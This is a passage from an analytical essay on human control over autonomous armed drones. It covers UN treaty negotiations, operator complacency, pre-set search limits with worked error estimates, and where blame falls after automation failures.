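The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a later meeting, records the chair's summary of the rest. The text requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law, requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, and includes accountability measures. Governments already interpret the text differently. Russia told the meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Türkiye had put on record that the text sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

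The Washington Post reported that US and Russian diplomats had weakened the draft in about 15 hours of closed talks. According to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays the story, they removed a provision requiring a person to check certain AI-identified military targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gives a similar account of the Post's report. The Post relied on unnamed people and documents, but Austria complained publicly that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

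A duty to check targets would have given investigators a reason to ask who checked a target and how, though it would not have guaranteed real checks, since a reviewer can meet it in 20 seconds. The diplomats also reportedly deleted the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. This deletion may matter more for jammed drones, because a commander who sets limits before launch can rely on them only if the weapon behaves predictably within them. The surviving requirement to understand a weapon's effects partly overlaps with the deleted one.

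The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews reports that experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and will recommend its legal form in 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the experts' mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and, Anews reports, pointed to a call by 163 states at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument. An organisation that buys armed drones in the next two years will have no dedicated international rule on how closely people must supervise them, although the existing law of war still applies.

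### Can live approval still provide control?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that much human control has already lost its meaning in practice. They studied air-defence systems, including Patriot, and concluded that decades of automation had left operators with a minimal role in specific targeting decisions. In their view, operators need to understand both the situation and how the system selects targets, and they must be able to question its output. Speed and complexity undermine all three, and each new system that armed forces accept makes the operator's reduced role seem more normal.

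The evidence on complacency supports Bode and Watts's main claim, that a human presence doesn't establish human control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* also notes that adding a person guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human ability. But the training experiments and the study of West Point cadets showed that the quality of people's checking varies widely, so not all live approval is meaningless. An approval step that catches 5 per cent of wrong attacks is close to a formality, but one that catches 70 per cent saves lives, even if the operators are less attentive than their manual requires. Bode and Watts's argument therefore shifts the burden to the armed force to show what share of wrong attacks its operators catch.

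Others would place control earlier, in testing and in limits on area, time and type of target. Roorda's argument, the ICRC's proposed restrictions and part of British policy all point this way, and limits have a real advantage over operators because they don't get bored. Suppose a drone searches for military lorries, and its software mistakes 1 per cent of civilian lorries for them. Two civilian lorries an hour pass through each square kilometre. The expected number of mistakes is

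(area) × (hours) × 2 × 0.01

A drone that searches 50 square kilometres for two hours will misidentify two civilian lorries on average. If it searches 5 square kilometres for half an hour, the average falls to 0.05. The tighter limits reduce mistakes by a factor of 40, which an operator could match only by catching 97.5 per cent of them. The limits also work without a radio link.

Limits on the search area don't eliminate complacency, because the planners who set them can become complacent too. A planner who has drawn the same area every day for a month may stop checking whether refugees have begun to use the road. The traffic estimate of two lorries an hour would then be wrong, and no one could correct it after launch. Commanders will also want to enlarge the area, because a smaller one contains fewer real targets. Still, planners usually have more time than an operator who must decide before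 a countdown ends, and a colleague can check their work before the drone leaves. If planners have to record the evidence that an area is clear, and the date of that evidence, a reviewer can see when they have just copied yesterday's entry.

Some officers and officials argue that speed and jamming have made live approval impractical and that armed forces should stop insisting on it. They are right about some weapons. An operator can't assess every drone in a mass attack on a city, and an operator without a link can't approve anything. If a system requires approval in these conditions, decisions will be either late or automatic, and a complacent operator would make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

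A lost link or a short deadline doesn't by itself justify attacking without approval. A drone that loses its link can turn back, land or continue only to a target that a person has already chosen. Bainbridge argued against automating where a failure would be both unacceptable and too fast to correct, and that argument also applies to a drone that searches for people in a town. The pace of an attack is also often a choice. A Patriot crew has to respond before incoming missiles hit, but reviewers may be short of time only because a commander wants 1,000 targets in a day.

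The three positions conflict less when applied to particular missions. Live approval can provide real control over an attack that can wait, such as one on a building, if tests show that the reviewers catch errors. Control over an interceptor above a military base has to come mainly from rules and limits set beforehand. An armed drone that will search a populated area out of contact with its operators has neither safeguard unless its limits are tight enough to exclude civilians, which is rarely possible there.

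### The moral crumple zone

The person at the console is the easiest to blame after an accident, whoever sets the limits. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called this the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame as if they had complete control, even though their control was limited. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

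After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB had blamed both the company's safety failings and the operator's use of her phone. Elish's argument doesn't make the operator innocent, but it explains why punishing her alone would leave most of the causes in place.

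If an organisation adopted Article 36's demand for accountability without its demand for information, it could create a crumple zone, in which the final reviewer answers for an attack they had no means of judging. Organisations have an incentive to do this because paying one person to accept the blame is cheaper than redesigning the console. They also have less reason to prevent a failure if they can pass on most of the loss.

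To be fair, responsibility should depend on what each person knew and could change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, while some forms of civil liability require much less. A delivery company could therefore owe compensation for a damaged roof even if no one proves its operator was careless. Punishing the operator should require proof that they had the evidence, time and training to act, and chose not to.

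One useful check is whether another competent operator would probably have missed the same failure. If operators catch 34 per cent of silent failures in tests, as they did in the Naval Research Laboratory's experiment, an organisation with 30 such failures a year should expect about 20 misses, whoever is on duty. The managers who accepted that rate are more responsible for those misses than the operators at the console. An operator who disabled an alarm, or slept through a watch after a full night's rest, bears more of the responsibility, because most colleagues would not have done so.

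In the philosophers' account, anyone who takes over a system should first check that it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must not make this check unreasonably hard. An operator who sees before a flight that the camera is broken, or that 50 drones leave no time to look at any of them, should refuse the watch. That duty is fair only if operators can refuse without losing their jobs. If a supervisor orders the flight anyway, the supervisor should sign for that decision.

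People other than the operator may also be responsible for what a drone does. *An absurdist ethics of AI* describes how Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci extended the theory in 2021 to the whole chain from the developer to the government that uses a system. The law does not yet reflect this. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that a war-crimes prosecution requires human intent tied to a specific attack, which is hard to prove if the operators chose only a category of target and the drone killed someone out of their sight. He also criticises the September text for giving no responsibility to the companies that build these weapons, and wants enforceable duties for states and liability for manufacturers.

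It would be fairest to hold manufacturers liable for what they control, such as concealing a known failure or delivering a console that can't show how old its data are. They should not be liable when a commander ignores a clear warning. To tell these cases apart after an accident, investigators need earlier records showing who set the number of drones per operator, who chose the time allowed for each target and who accepted the measured rate of missed failures.
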